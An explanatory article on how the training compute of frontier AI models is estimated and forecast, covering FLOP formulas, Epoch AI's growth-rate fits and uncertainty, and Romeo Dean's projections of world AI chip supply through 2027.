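# Forecasting the compute used to train frontier AI, and what it implies for AI timelines

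## What does a compute forecast count?

Training compute is the amount of calculation a developer uses to produce one AI model. Today's language models are mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In training, a computer runs text through the function to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), compares the prediction with the real token, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. A large model trains on trillions of tokens. The work runs on AI chips such as Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell lines, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium series. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* calls these chips the most important physical input to AI systems. Epoch AI is a research organisation that collects data on AI development, and many public figures on compute come from it.

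Forecasters care about compute because developers who used more of it have generally obtained better models, and because its supply changes slowly enough to predict. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, so some of the data centres that will supply compute two years from now are already under construction.

The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, meaning a single addition or multiplication. It is easily confused with FLOP per second (FLOP/s), which measures speed. Some papers use petaflop/s-days instead. One petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or 8.64×10¹⁹ FLOP. Other papers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, while Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* counts them as two, as chip makers usually do. A reader who confuses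 the two conventions will be off by a factor of two. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) took about 3×10²³ FLOP, and Epoch AI estimates 2×10²⁵ for GPT-4 (2023). xAI's Grok 4 took about 5×10²⁶, and Epoch AI has listed it as the largest known training run.

### Two ways to estimate a training run

Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of training text can count the operations. Running one token through a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token, takes about two FLOP per parameter: one multiplication and one addition. This is the forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter contributed to the error. In every layer the computer has to calculate one set of gradients for the parameters and another for the layer's inputs, and each set costs about as much as the forward pass did. The backward pass therefore takes four FLOP per parameter, which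 brings the total to six:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so the formula gives 3.15×10²³ FLOP. The table in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14×10²³. The formula leaves out attention, the operation that relates the tokens of a text to one another. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, also leaves it out, because it typically took less than 10% of the total compute in the models of the time. Attention's share rises as models process longer texts.

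Some newer models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only part of the network, so only the active parameters count toward their training compute. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, follows this rule in its estimates for open models. It estimates that Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, took 1.7×10²⁴ FLOP to train. That is over five times GPT-3's compute for a model less than a twentieth of the size, so parameter count alone is a poor guide to training compute.

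Developers of the leading commercial models often publish neither number. The estimate then has to start from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a peak speed of about 10²⁰ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, or 10¹⁵ per chip. Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that a workload achieves in practice, and at 30% the cluster delivers 3×10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Over four months, or about 10.5 million seconds, that adds up to roughly 3×10²⁶ FLOP. Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025) attributes a run of this size to OpenAI in 2024. Dean wrote the forecast as the compute supplement to AI 2027, a scenario in which a leading AI company automates its own research during 2027.

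Chips run below their peak speed because they wait for data from memory and from other chips across the network, and because the calculation never divides perfectly among them. Epoch AI's *Estimation* puts typical utilisation in large training runs at 30–50%. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports a measured 558 trillion FLOP/s per H100, 56% of the 989 trillion peak, but on only 128 chips, which spend far less time waiting for the network than 100,000 would. Dean uses 30% in one table and 40% in a chart, which would change the estimate for the run above from 3×10²⁶ to 4×10²⁶ FLOP.

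The number format can matter more than that. A chip usually performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and Epoch AI counts both kinds of operation equally. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can therefore roughly double a run's recorded FLOP with the same chips in the same time. Dean gives two figures for one of his projected runs, 2×10²⁸ FLOP and 4×10²⁸ FLOP at 8-bit precision.

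Epoch AI counts operations when it can, because estimating compute from hardware usually requires a guess at utilisation. It also grades its estimates by their 90% intervals, which span a factor of 3 either way for a "confident" figure, 10 for a "likely" one and about 31 for a "speculative" one. GPT-4's figure is speculative because it rests on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the run. When even such reports are missing, Epoch AI infers the probable compute from benchmark scores. It rightly warns against using these figures to study how compute relates to benchmark scores, because producing them already involved assuming that relationship.

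### One run, one company, the world

Much confusion about compute comes from mixing up quantities that differ by large factors. The table uses Dean's estimates for OpenAI in 2024. His split of the company's compute is mostly educated guesswork, so only the rough proportions matter.

| Quantity | What it covers | Size in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of one model | The run or runs that produced it | 3×10²⁶ FLOP |
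| A company's R&D compute | Final training runs, experiments, data generation, unreleased models | About 1.6×10²⁷ FLOP |
| A company's total compute | R&D compute plus running models for customers | 2.5×10²⁷ FLOP |
| The world's stock of AI chips | Every AI chip, whoever uses it | 8.5 million H100s' worth at year's end |

The single large training run accounted for about an eighth of OpenAI's compute bill for the year, so treating the whole bill as the cost of training its next model would give an estimate about eight times too high.

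The last row has a different unit because a stock of chips is a capacity, which produces FLOP only over time. One H100 at 30% utilisation performs about 10²² FLOP in a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Around 16 million of those were running if installation takes three months, and around 12 million if it takes six. At that rate, 16 million H100s could perform 1.5×10²⁹ FLOP in a year, some 300 times the estimate for Grok 4, but the world's chips are also used for much besides training the largest models.

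A company's share of the stock also depends on whether one counts the chips it owns or the chips it uses. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they use from cloud companies. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but Epoch AI guesses that slightly under half of that served Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, and the rest went to cloud customers and uses such as recommender systems. OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, or 10–15% of the compute that was running. This excludes the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, which might add another quarter to that figure. Use is the relevant measure for forecasting the next model, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes a dataset that tracks it separately from ownership.

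### H100-equivalents

Because chips differ in speed, forecasters express quantities of them in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s with the same processing performance. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 comes to about 2.3 H100e, and Nvidia's older A100 to about 0.32 in Epoch AI's data on individual chips. Dean multiplies a chip's operations per second by the bit width of the numbers, and he leaves out chips less than about a quarter as efficient as an H100. The two methods mostly agree, since halving the bit width usually doubles the speed. Both use the chips' specifications, so they don't account for how fast the chips run in practice. That uncertainty is in addition to the uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales, whose intervals typically span a factor of two.

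FLOP is a good measure for training, where the amount of arithmetic limits the speed, but a much less good one for inference, the running of trained models. A language model produces its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip must read the parameters from memory, along with stored intermediate results for the text so far. Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, and runs on a chip that reads 3.6 trillion bytes a second, which is Dean's figure for the H100. Reading the parameters once takes about 19 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token, 140 billion FLOP, takes less than 0.2 milliseconds at peak speed. With a single user, the processor would be idle about 99% of the time. Operators get around this by serving many users together, so that the chip produces a token for each of them every time it reads the parameters, but each conversation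 adds its own stored results to what the chip must hold and read. Training largely avoids the problem because the whole text is known in advance, so the chip can process thousands of tokens each time it reads the parameters.

H100e does not capture differences in memory between chips. Nvidia's H200 counts as one H100e, but IFP, an American think tank, explains that it combines the H100's logic die with more advanced memory, in six stacks instead of five, which makes it better at inference. Dean, who switches to memory bandwidth to estimate how many AI researchers a company could run, rates the H200 at 1.3 H100s. The choice of unit also affects growth rates. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute grew 2.6-fold, so a projection of the number of agents based on H100e alone would have been well below the actual figure.

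### From compute to capability

The case for forecasting from compute rests on scaling laws, empirical curves that relate a model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, to the resources that went into training. A common form is

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Researchers fit the constants to many smaller runs; E is the error that would remain however large the model and its data became. Since compute is about 6 × N × D, every compute budget has a best split between a larger model and more text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) gives 4.3 trillion tokens as the right amount for a model of GPT-3's size by one method of fitting and 12 trillion by another. GPT-3 had 0.3 trillion. OpenAI had trained a model far too large for its data, and the same FLOP could have bought a lower loss.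 A FLOP count therefore predicts the loss only for a given recipe, and the disagreement between the two methods, nearly a factor of three, shows how loosely even careful fits pin the recipe down.

Prediction error also differs from capability. The loss averages over every kind of text, so a small drop may leave one skill unchanged and make another usable for the first time. Epoch AI finds that compute predicts benchmark scores within a family of similar models. Compute and scores are also correlated across families, which differ in design and data, but less predictably. In 2024 Epoch AI nevertheless called compute the best available predictor of broad capabilities, and attributed about two-thirds of a decade's improvement in language models to larger scale.

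Better methods probably account for much of the rest, and effective compute attempts to count them in the same units. It is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. Algorithmic efficiency rises when developers need less compute to reach a fixed level of performance. If a model needs only a ninth of the compute it needed two years earlier, a run of 3×10²⁶ FLOP with the new methods has an effective compute of 2.7×10²⁷ FLOP in terms of the old ones. Researchers can't measure effective compute directly, so they infer it by comparing models that reach the same score with different amounts of training compute. The multiplication assumes that an improvement raises efficiency by the same factor in small and large runs.

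The forecast also involves some measure of what models can do. One such measure is the time horizon, developed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes. Its 80% horizon is shorter because it succeeds that often only on easier tasks.

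Another measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. In Epoch AI's table, OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024 and its successor o3 scored 147.1 four months later. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. The points have no everyday meaning, so a forecaster still has to decide which score would amount to, say, an AI that can do a software engineer's job. Scores from different editions of the index may not match exactly, because Epoch AI moved to a new statistical model in November 2026, according to its *Our latest work*.

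Epoch AI finds that progress on both measures accelerated in 2024, by 90% on the ECI in April and by 40% on METR's time horizon in October. It connects this with reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its attempts succeed. Epoch AI still describes training compute with a single growth rate since 2020, but data on closed models has been sparse since early 2025, so a change in compute growth could have gone unseen. On the available figures, though, a year's growth in compute was accompanied by a larger gain in capability after 2024 than before.

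### Growth rates, and the chain from chips to dates

Compute forecasts can state the same growth as a yearly multiple, as orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year, or as a doubling time. A quantity that grows by a factor of g each year gains log₁₀ g orders of magnitude per year and doubles every 12 × log₁₀ 2 / log₁₀ g months. Fivefold yearly growth is therefore about 0.7 orders of magnitude per year, with a doubling time of 12 × 0.301 / 0.699, or about 5.2 months.

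| Growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Doubling time | What grows at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.49× | 0.17 | 21 months | Chip performance per dollar since 2023 (Epoch AI) |
| 2.25× | 0.35 | 10 months | World stock of AI chips, projected to 2027 (Dean) |
| 2.5× | 0.40 | 9 months | Computing power of the chips sold each quarter since 2024 (Epoch AI) |
| 3.4× | 0.53 | 7 months | The leading AI company's compute, projected to 2027 (Dean) |
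| 5× | 0.70 | 5.2 months | Training compute of frontier language models since 2020 (Epoch AI) |

Orders of magnitude are convenient because you can add them instead of multiplying growth factors. Dean puts annual growth at 2.25-fold for the world's stock of compute and 1.5-fold for the leading company's share of it. These are 0.35 and 0.18 orders of magnitude, which add up to 0.53, or 3.4-fold annual growth in that company's compute. Orders of magnitude also make it easy to convert errors in compute into errors in time. If compute grows fivefold a year, an error of a factor of 3 shifts a forecast by about eight months, and a factor of 10 shifts it by about seventeen.

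A forecast of AI timelines goes from chip supply to company share, internal allocation, effective compute, capability and finally a date. Agent-1, a fictional model in AI 2027, illustrates the first steps. Dean assumes that 18 million H100e exist during its training, and that the leading company uses 9% of them and devotes 40% of its share to training runs, which leaves about 650,000. Eight months at 30% utilisation then give 4×10²⁷ FLOP, as in his table. If the chip total, company share and training share were each 1.5 times the true value, the compute estimate would be 3.4 times too large, which would put the run about nine months early on a trend of fivefold growth a year. Multiplying training compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency gives effective compute, a fitted curve converts that into a time horizon or an ECI score, and the forecast date is when the curve crosses a chosen threshold.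 Chip and FLOP estimates can later be checked against sales records and published models, but the threshold depends on a judgement about what a score would mean outside the test, which can't be settled with better chip data.

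## How fast has training compute grown, and how sure is the figure?

The training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's dashboard of November 2026, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. The uncertainty compounds, so three years of growth would multiply compute by 64 at the lower rate and by 216 at the upper rate. Forecasters also have to decide whether the rate still applies, which people have misjudged before.

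### Forecasts from 2018 and 2022

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018), better known as "AI and Compute", estimated that the compute used to train well-known AI systems had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5-fold a year. It increased more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet, the image classifier that popularised deep learning, and AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program that DeepMind published in October 2017. Two months after OpenAI's estimate, Carey replied in *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018) that experiments growing at that pace would quickly become unaffordable.

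In 2022 CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that the growth in training compute "cannot be sustained for long" and might already be slowing. Training was expensive, chips were scarce, and very large models caused congestion among the many processors used to train them. CSET expected researchers to turn to better algorithms and specialised applications, and it advised governments to invest in talent instead of simply outspending rivals on computing power.

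Growth did seem to be slowing. CSET put one of the largest models of 2020 at 600,000 times AlexNet's compute, only about twice the multiple OpenAI found for AlphaGo Zero. At the rate OpenAI reported in 2018, compute should have doubled nine times in the two and a half years between those models.

CSET was right that the 2018 rate would end. If that rate had continued from AlphaGo Zero until July 2025, the largest run would have taken about 2×10³¹ FLOP, some 50,000 times the estimate for Grok 4. But developers kept moving to larger runs. GPT-4 took nearly 70 times as much compute as GPT-3, and Grok 4 took about 24 times as much as GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million.

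### Choosing the models and fitting the line

Epoch AI's estimate starts from a database of AI models. Its *Inclusion* lists several ways a model can count as notable, including more than 5,000 citations, over a million monthly users, state-of-the-art results, or a training cost above the greater of $1 million and 1% of the record. A model counts as frontier if it was among the largest by training compute when it came out, and it stays in the sample when larger ones follow. The current figure uses the top five language models. In 2024 Epoch AI used the top ten and found that the number chosen made little difference.

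The next step is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of training compute:

log₁₀ C = a + b × t

where C is a model's training compute and t its publication date in years. The slope b is the growth in orders of magnitude per year, about 0.7 on the current trend.

The estimated growth rate depends on the starting year. The compute used to train notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year between June 2017 and May 2024, because language models started small and caught up with the largest AI systems of other kinds. Epoch AI found that growth for the ten largest language models slowed to fivefold a year (interval 3.1 to 7.3) around mid-2020, about when GPT-3 came out, though the slowdown could have happened anywhere from April 2019 to December 2021. A trend line starting in 2017 would combine the catch-up period with the slower growth that followed.

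"Frontier" here means the largest models, which are often not the best. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) points out that most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. That is growth of at most 1.55-fold a year, while the compute of the largest runs grew several times faster. The fivefold trend is therefore the wrong series for predicting the compute of the best model on the market.

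The interval around the slope reflects how widely the models scatter around the line. It leaves out errors that many estimates share, and Epoch AI assumes that its estimates are unbiased. If every estimate were too high by the same factor, the slope would stay the same. But if only the recent estimates were double the true values, five years of apparent fivefold annual growth would really have been about 4.4-fold a year.

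Growth estimates over short periods are very uncertain. For notable models between February 2022 and May 2024, Epoch AI found that training compute grew 4.4-fold a year, with an interval of 1.5 to 11.8. That interval includes both a sharp slowdown and the pace reported in OpenAI's 2018 analysis.

### How good are the individual estimates?

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis of the estimate |
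|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1×10²³ | Published parameters and tokens |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1×10²⁵ | Secondhand reports on hardware and duration |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0×10²⁵ | Hardware details and benchmark scores |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8×10²⁵ | Published parameters and tokens |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5×10²⁶ | xAI's statements, hardware and training time |
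| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 2.1×10²⁶ | No disclosure; an earlier estimate was 6.4×10²⁵ |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0×10²⁶ | xAI's statements and an assumed increase over Grok 3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | No figure | Probably less than GPT-4.5 |

Only the compute estimates for GPT-3 and Llama 3.1 405B are close to measurements, because their developers published the numbers that go into the formula. The estimates for the largest runs, which determine where the trend line ends, depend much more on judgement.

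The later estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute is more than three times the earlier one, which was based on benchmark scores. Epoch AI tested that method by holding out models whose compute is known and predicting their compute from the other models. The predictions were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and for DeepSeek-V2 the method gave 4.6×10²⁴ FLOP instead of 1.0×10²⁴. Epoch AI doesn't apply the method to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because their scores also reflect the extra compute they use when answering, so o1 and o3 have no estimate.

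The estimate of 5×10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4 may be too high. Epoch AI estimates that the training took 246 million H100-hours, based largely on public statements by xAI that it calls "often vague". At the H100's 16-bit peak, that many hours could supply at most 8.8×10²⁶ FLOP. Reaching 5×10²⁶ would therefore require 57% utilisation, above the 30–50% that Epoch AI considers typical, unless xAI did part of the work in faster 8-bit arithmetic. At 30–50% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, the run would come to between 2.6 and 4.4×10²⁶ FLOP, and Grok 4 might not have used more compute than Grok 3.

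A factor-of-two error in the first or last estimate affects the calculated growth rate less over a longer period. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, estimated training compute grew by an average of 4.2-fold a year. Halving the estimate for Grok 4 would lower that to 3.7-fold.

### The AlphaGo problem

The estimated growth rate depends on whether the sample includes two unusual models, the 2017 Go programs AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI left them out of its main fit for frontier models of all kinds because most of their training compute went into simulating games to produce training data. Including them makes the early part of the trend look steeper and the later part flatter. In the best fit, growth then slows in 2018 to only 3.3-fold a year, with an interval of 2.8 to 4.1.

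The shape of the line matters about as much. Epoch AI also tried a version that may jump as well as bend at the break:

| Growth per year after the break | Line bends | Line bends and jumps |
|---|---|---|
| Without the two AlphaGo models | 4.2× | 4.8× |
| With the two AlphaGo models | 3.3× | 4.4× |

With the AlphaGo models included, the version with a jump scores slightly better on Epoch AI's criterion for comparing fits. So the low figure of 3.3 depends on two choices, neither of which is obviously right.

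The estimates for the AlphaGo models have changed too. Epoch AI's later table lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5×10²⁰ FLOP, about 1,400 times AlexNet's compute, whereas OpenAI had estimated 300,000 times. Epoch AI doesn't explain the lower value there. Leaving out the simulated games would lower the count, but it is unclear whether that explains the difference. At the new value, AlphaGo Zero would have used less compute than GNMT, Google's 2016 translation system, and would hardly affect the trend line. The current estimate of fivefold growth avoids this problem because it covers only language models from 2020 onward.

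Epoch AI also checked its rates by projecting forward from GPT-3. Fourfold yearly growth gives 1×10²⁵ FLOP for the largest run in March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, and fivefold growth gives 3×10²⁵. GPT-4's estimated training compute, 2×10²⁵ FLOP, lies between them. This is a weak test, because the data behind those rates already included GPT-4. With only the data from before GPT-3, Epoch AI would have found growth of 3.2-fold a year for notable models and 6.9-fold for frontier models. Projecting at those rates gives 8×10²⁴ and 7×10²⁵ FLOP for March 2023. The GPT-4 estimate lies within that range too, but after less than three years of projection, the top of the range is about nine times the bottom.

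### Where the growth came from

Most of the growth came from higher spending. Epoch AI reports that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year and that chip performance per dollar has risen 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Their product is 5.2, close to the fivefold annual growth in compute. Spending accounts for about three quarters of that growth on a logarithmic scale.

The close match is partly luck. The figure for performance per dollar covers all AI chips sold, including the many that never train a frontier model, and it starts three years later than the compute trend. Performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to account for most new spending. For an earlier period, 2009 to 2022, Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* found that the cost of final training runs grew 0.49 orders of magnitude, or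 3.1-fold, a year. Spending growth has been fairly steady across two different periods, although the two studies cover different sets of models.

The same growth can be divided by what developers did with the money: they used more chips, faster chips and longer runs. Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each of these for the largest models since 2018:

| Component | Growth per year | 80% interval |
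|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91 |
| Length of the run | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71 |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48 |
| Training compute, estimated directly | 4.17× | 3.74–4.62 |

The growth rates of the three components multiply to only 3.6-fold a year, because each rate comes from a different sample of models, depending on which details developers disclosed. For the models with all three details, the product grew 4.3-fold a year, which agrees with the direct estimate. Utilisation may also have improved by about 1.1-fold a year, but Epoch AI had figures for only 22 models and left it out.

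Combining these components with the ones in dollars would count the same growth twice, because growth in spending already includes the cost of longer runs and larger clusters. It is also unlikely that every component will keep growing at its current rate. Epoch AI finds that the training runs of the largest language models have lengthened 1.4-fold a year since 2020, but it sees economic reasons not to train for longer than about nine months.

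### Reinforcement learning and the missing models

Epoch AI concludes that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, although every earlier GPT model had taken more than the one before. The reason is how OpenAI divided compute between pre-training, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict text, and post-training, much of which is now reinforcement learning on tasks such as coding and mathematics. Until about September 2024, most language models received roughly 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training. New methods for reasoning models then let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that used to spend $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same result after cutting pre-training to $20 million and leaving post-training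 unchanged.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments, training tasks and time, and competitors were already ahead in coding. It trained a smaller model instead. Its spending on R&D compute still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5's smaller training run doesn't suggest that OpenAI was short of money for compute.

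The saving could only be temporary. By one estimate that Epoch AI cites, developers can increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1% of pre-training compute would match it within eight months, and further increases would then add substantially to the total. Epoch AI therefore expected training compute to return to its earlier trend, and GPT-6 to need more compute than GPT-4.5.

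Reinforcement learning also makes the total harder to define. Epoch AI records fine-tuning, meaning further training of an already pre-trained model in a distinct phase, in a separate column of its database. That made little difference while post-training was 1% of the total. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, appears in Epoch AI's table at 4.0×10²⁴ FLOP against V3's 3.4×10²⁴, which suggests that the later training added nearly a fifth. A forecaster who compares a total for one model with a pre-training figure for another will see growth or decline that never happened. It is also unclear whether a model's total should include the compute a larger model used to write its training data. If it should, some models that look efficient would have high totals. The figure for AlphaGo likewise depends on whether producing the data counts as training.

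Chip time can also be misleading. In reinforcement learning, the model must first generate its attempts token by token, which leaves much of each processor idle. Epoch AI assumes a utilisation of 5–20% for this stage and 15–35% for pre-training. At the midpoints of those ranges, the same chips perform half as many FLOP in the same time when generating attempts as they do in pre-training. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reports xAI's claim that it used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. If xAI was counting chip-hours, readers could easily overestimate how many FLOP the chips performed.

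### Has the trend continued since 2025?

Public data on training compute nearly stops with Grok 4. In Epoch AI's table of notable models, which runs to September 2025, the largest model after Grok 4 is Alibaba's Qwen3-Max at 1.5×10²⁵ FLOP, about a thirtieth of Grok 4's figure. Epoch AI's dashboard is more recent, but its 10,000-fold total corresponds to only 5.7 years of fivefold annual growth. At that rate, growth from the start of 2020 to November 2026 would have been about 60,000-fold. The rate therefore seems to describe the years up to late 2025, so applying it to 2026 is an extrapolation.

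If the trend continues from Grok 4, the largest training run in November 2026 would use about 4×10²⁷ FLOP, or between 3×10²⁷ and 5.5×10²⁷ using the bounds of Epoch AI's interval. Developers have published nothing that would confirm or refute this. Informal estimates for some of the largest models of 2026 are around 10²⁷ FLOP, but they rest on guesses about model size and hardware.

Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, expected slower growth. After GPT-5's release, he said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he did not expect a new pre-training run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027. Such a run would use at least 200,000 chips for months, and he estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 at the start of 2025, which it also needed for customers and experiments. On the fivefold trend, the largest run would have passed 10²⁷ FLOP around the end of 2025. His forecast covered only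 pre-training, so heavy use of reinforcement learning could still have kept total training compute closer to the trend.

Growth in spending is some indirect evidence that the trend could continue. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute grows fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, and that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If each dollar also bought 1.49 times as much compute every year, the two companies' total compute would grow 4.5- to 6-fold a year. That would be enough to sustain fivefold growth in the compute used for training runs if the largest run kept its share of the total. GPT-5 is a reason to doubt that the largest run kept its share. If the largest run of November 2026 took 10²⁷ FLOP, it would be about eleven months behind the trend, even though the companies had the money to keep up.

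## How is the world's future supply of AI chips projected?

Higher spending raises training compute only if there are enough chips to buy. Supply-side forecasters therefore estimate how many AI chips factories will make each year and how fast those chips will be, then add that output to the existing stock. Dean used this method in April 2025 to project that the world's stock would grow from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027.

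### From silicon area to H100-equivalents

Dean splits each year's output into an amount of silicon and the speed of that silicon:

annual production in H100e = chip area produced × performance per unit of area

One unit of area is the size of an H100, and the H100's performance per unit of area is set to 1. Measuring area instead of counting chips avoids counting the same growth twice. Dean expects Nvidia's Rubin GPU, which he takes as the standard chip of 2027, to be six times as fast as an H100, but it also contains about 2.4 times as much silicon, so the same factory output yields fewer of them. The gain per unit of area is 6 / 2.4 = 2.5 over three years, or about 1.35-fold a year, which agrees with the historical trend Dean takes from Epoch AI. He attributes most of the step from Blackwell to Rubin to a finer manufacturing process at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all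 leading AI chips.

He expects the area produced to grow 1.65-fold a year. Multiplied by 1.35, that gives 2.23, which he rounds to 2.25.

| Year | Chip area produced (millions of H100-sized chips) | Performance per area (H100 = 1) | Production (million H100e) | Stock at year's end (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 0.66 | 2 | 4 |
| 2024 | 5.5 | 0.9 | 5 | 8.5 |
| 2025 | 9 | 1.22 | 11 | 18 |
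| 2026 | 16 | 1.64 | 25 | 40 |
| 2027 | 25 | 2.4 | 60 | 100 |

The figure of 2.4 for 2027 includes a small increase for chips that AI helps to design. Without that increase, the figure would be 2.2 and production would be 55 million.

Dean uses the 2.25-fold annual growth in production as the growth rate for the stock too. That is reasonable here because when production more than doubles every year, most of the stock is always recent. More than half of the 100 million H100e projected for the end of 2027 would have been made that year. A forecaster could have reached nearly the same rate without modeling factories, since Epoch AI found that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. But Dean's breakdown also helps identify what could end the trend.

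### Wafers, packaging and memory

An AI chip needs logic dies, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging, which come from different production lines. TSMC makes the logic dies by printing the circuits that do the arithmetic onto silicon discs called wafers, then cutting the wafers up. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM by stacking memory chips and connecting the layers. TSMC then joins the logic dies and HBM through advanced packaging. Its main method, CoWoS, places them side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because conventional packaging can't fit enough connections between them. A chip needs all three to work, so the scarcest one limits how fast total output can grow.

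Dean expects packaging and memory to be the scarce inputs through 2027. Capacity for each grew about 2.5-fold from 2023 to 2024, but suppliers planned or projected growth of only about 1.6-fold a year after that. Dean thinks they will beat those figures and double capacity each year, but he divides by 1.2 because each generation is harder to make, with more complex packaging and memory stacks that go from 8 layers to 12 and then 16. This gives growth of roughly 1.65-fold a year. Both the 2 and the 1.2 are judgements, and the result happens to be close to the suppliers' own figure.

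Wafers looked far less scarce than packaging because AI used so few of them. Dean estimates that in 2023 AI chips took at most 3% of TSMC's output on N5 and N3, then its two most advanced process families. Phones and PCs used most of the rest, so AI companies could get more wafers by outbidding other customers. Some of the lines were also running at only 70% of capacity. Packaging was harder to expand because AI chips already filled most of the packaging lines, so getting more meant building new ones. If AI's 3% share of wafers doubled every year, it would reach 48% in 2027 (Dean says about 40%), even if TSMC added no capacity.

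Once AI's share is near half, it can't keep doubling, so growth has to come mostly from new factories. Dean puts TSMC's expansion at about 15% a year. Allowing for some further gain in AI's share, he expects growth in AI chip production to fall from 1.65-fold to around 1.25-fold a year after 2027. If chips still improve 1.35-fold a year, annual output in H100e would then grow about 1.7-fold instead of 2.2-fold.

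Dean's assumptions for 2025 have held up well. Epoch AI puts TSMC's CoWoS capacity at 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000–75,000 a year later. Using the midpoints, capacity grew 1.9-fold, close to the doubling Dean assumed and well above the 1.6-fold growth in TSMC's plans. Micron's estimates of the HBM market, which Epoch AI also uses, rose from $18 billion to $35 billion. That is also 1.9-fold growth, though higher prices may account for part of it. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM in 2025 but only about 12% of its advanced logic, which is equal to 3% doubled twice.

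### Chips sold and chips installed

Nobody publishes a count of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how it estimates the number of chips from Nvidia, the largest supplier. Epoch AI takes the revenue from AI computing hardware that Nvidia reports each quarter, divides it among chip models using the company's comments to investors, and divides each model's share by its estimated average price. These estimates can be checked against shipment totals that Nvidia's chief executive later gave. By his figures, Nvidia had shipped 3 million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025, while Epoch AI's model gave 2.54 million, about 15% fewer. For the older Hopper generation, the model gave 4.3 million, compared with Nvidia's figure of 4 million. Epoch AI bases its estimates for Google's chips on the revenue of Broadcom, Google's manufacturing partner. Its estimates for Amazon's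 chips are the least certain.

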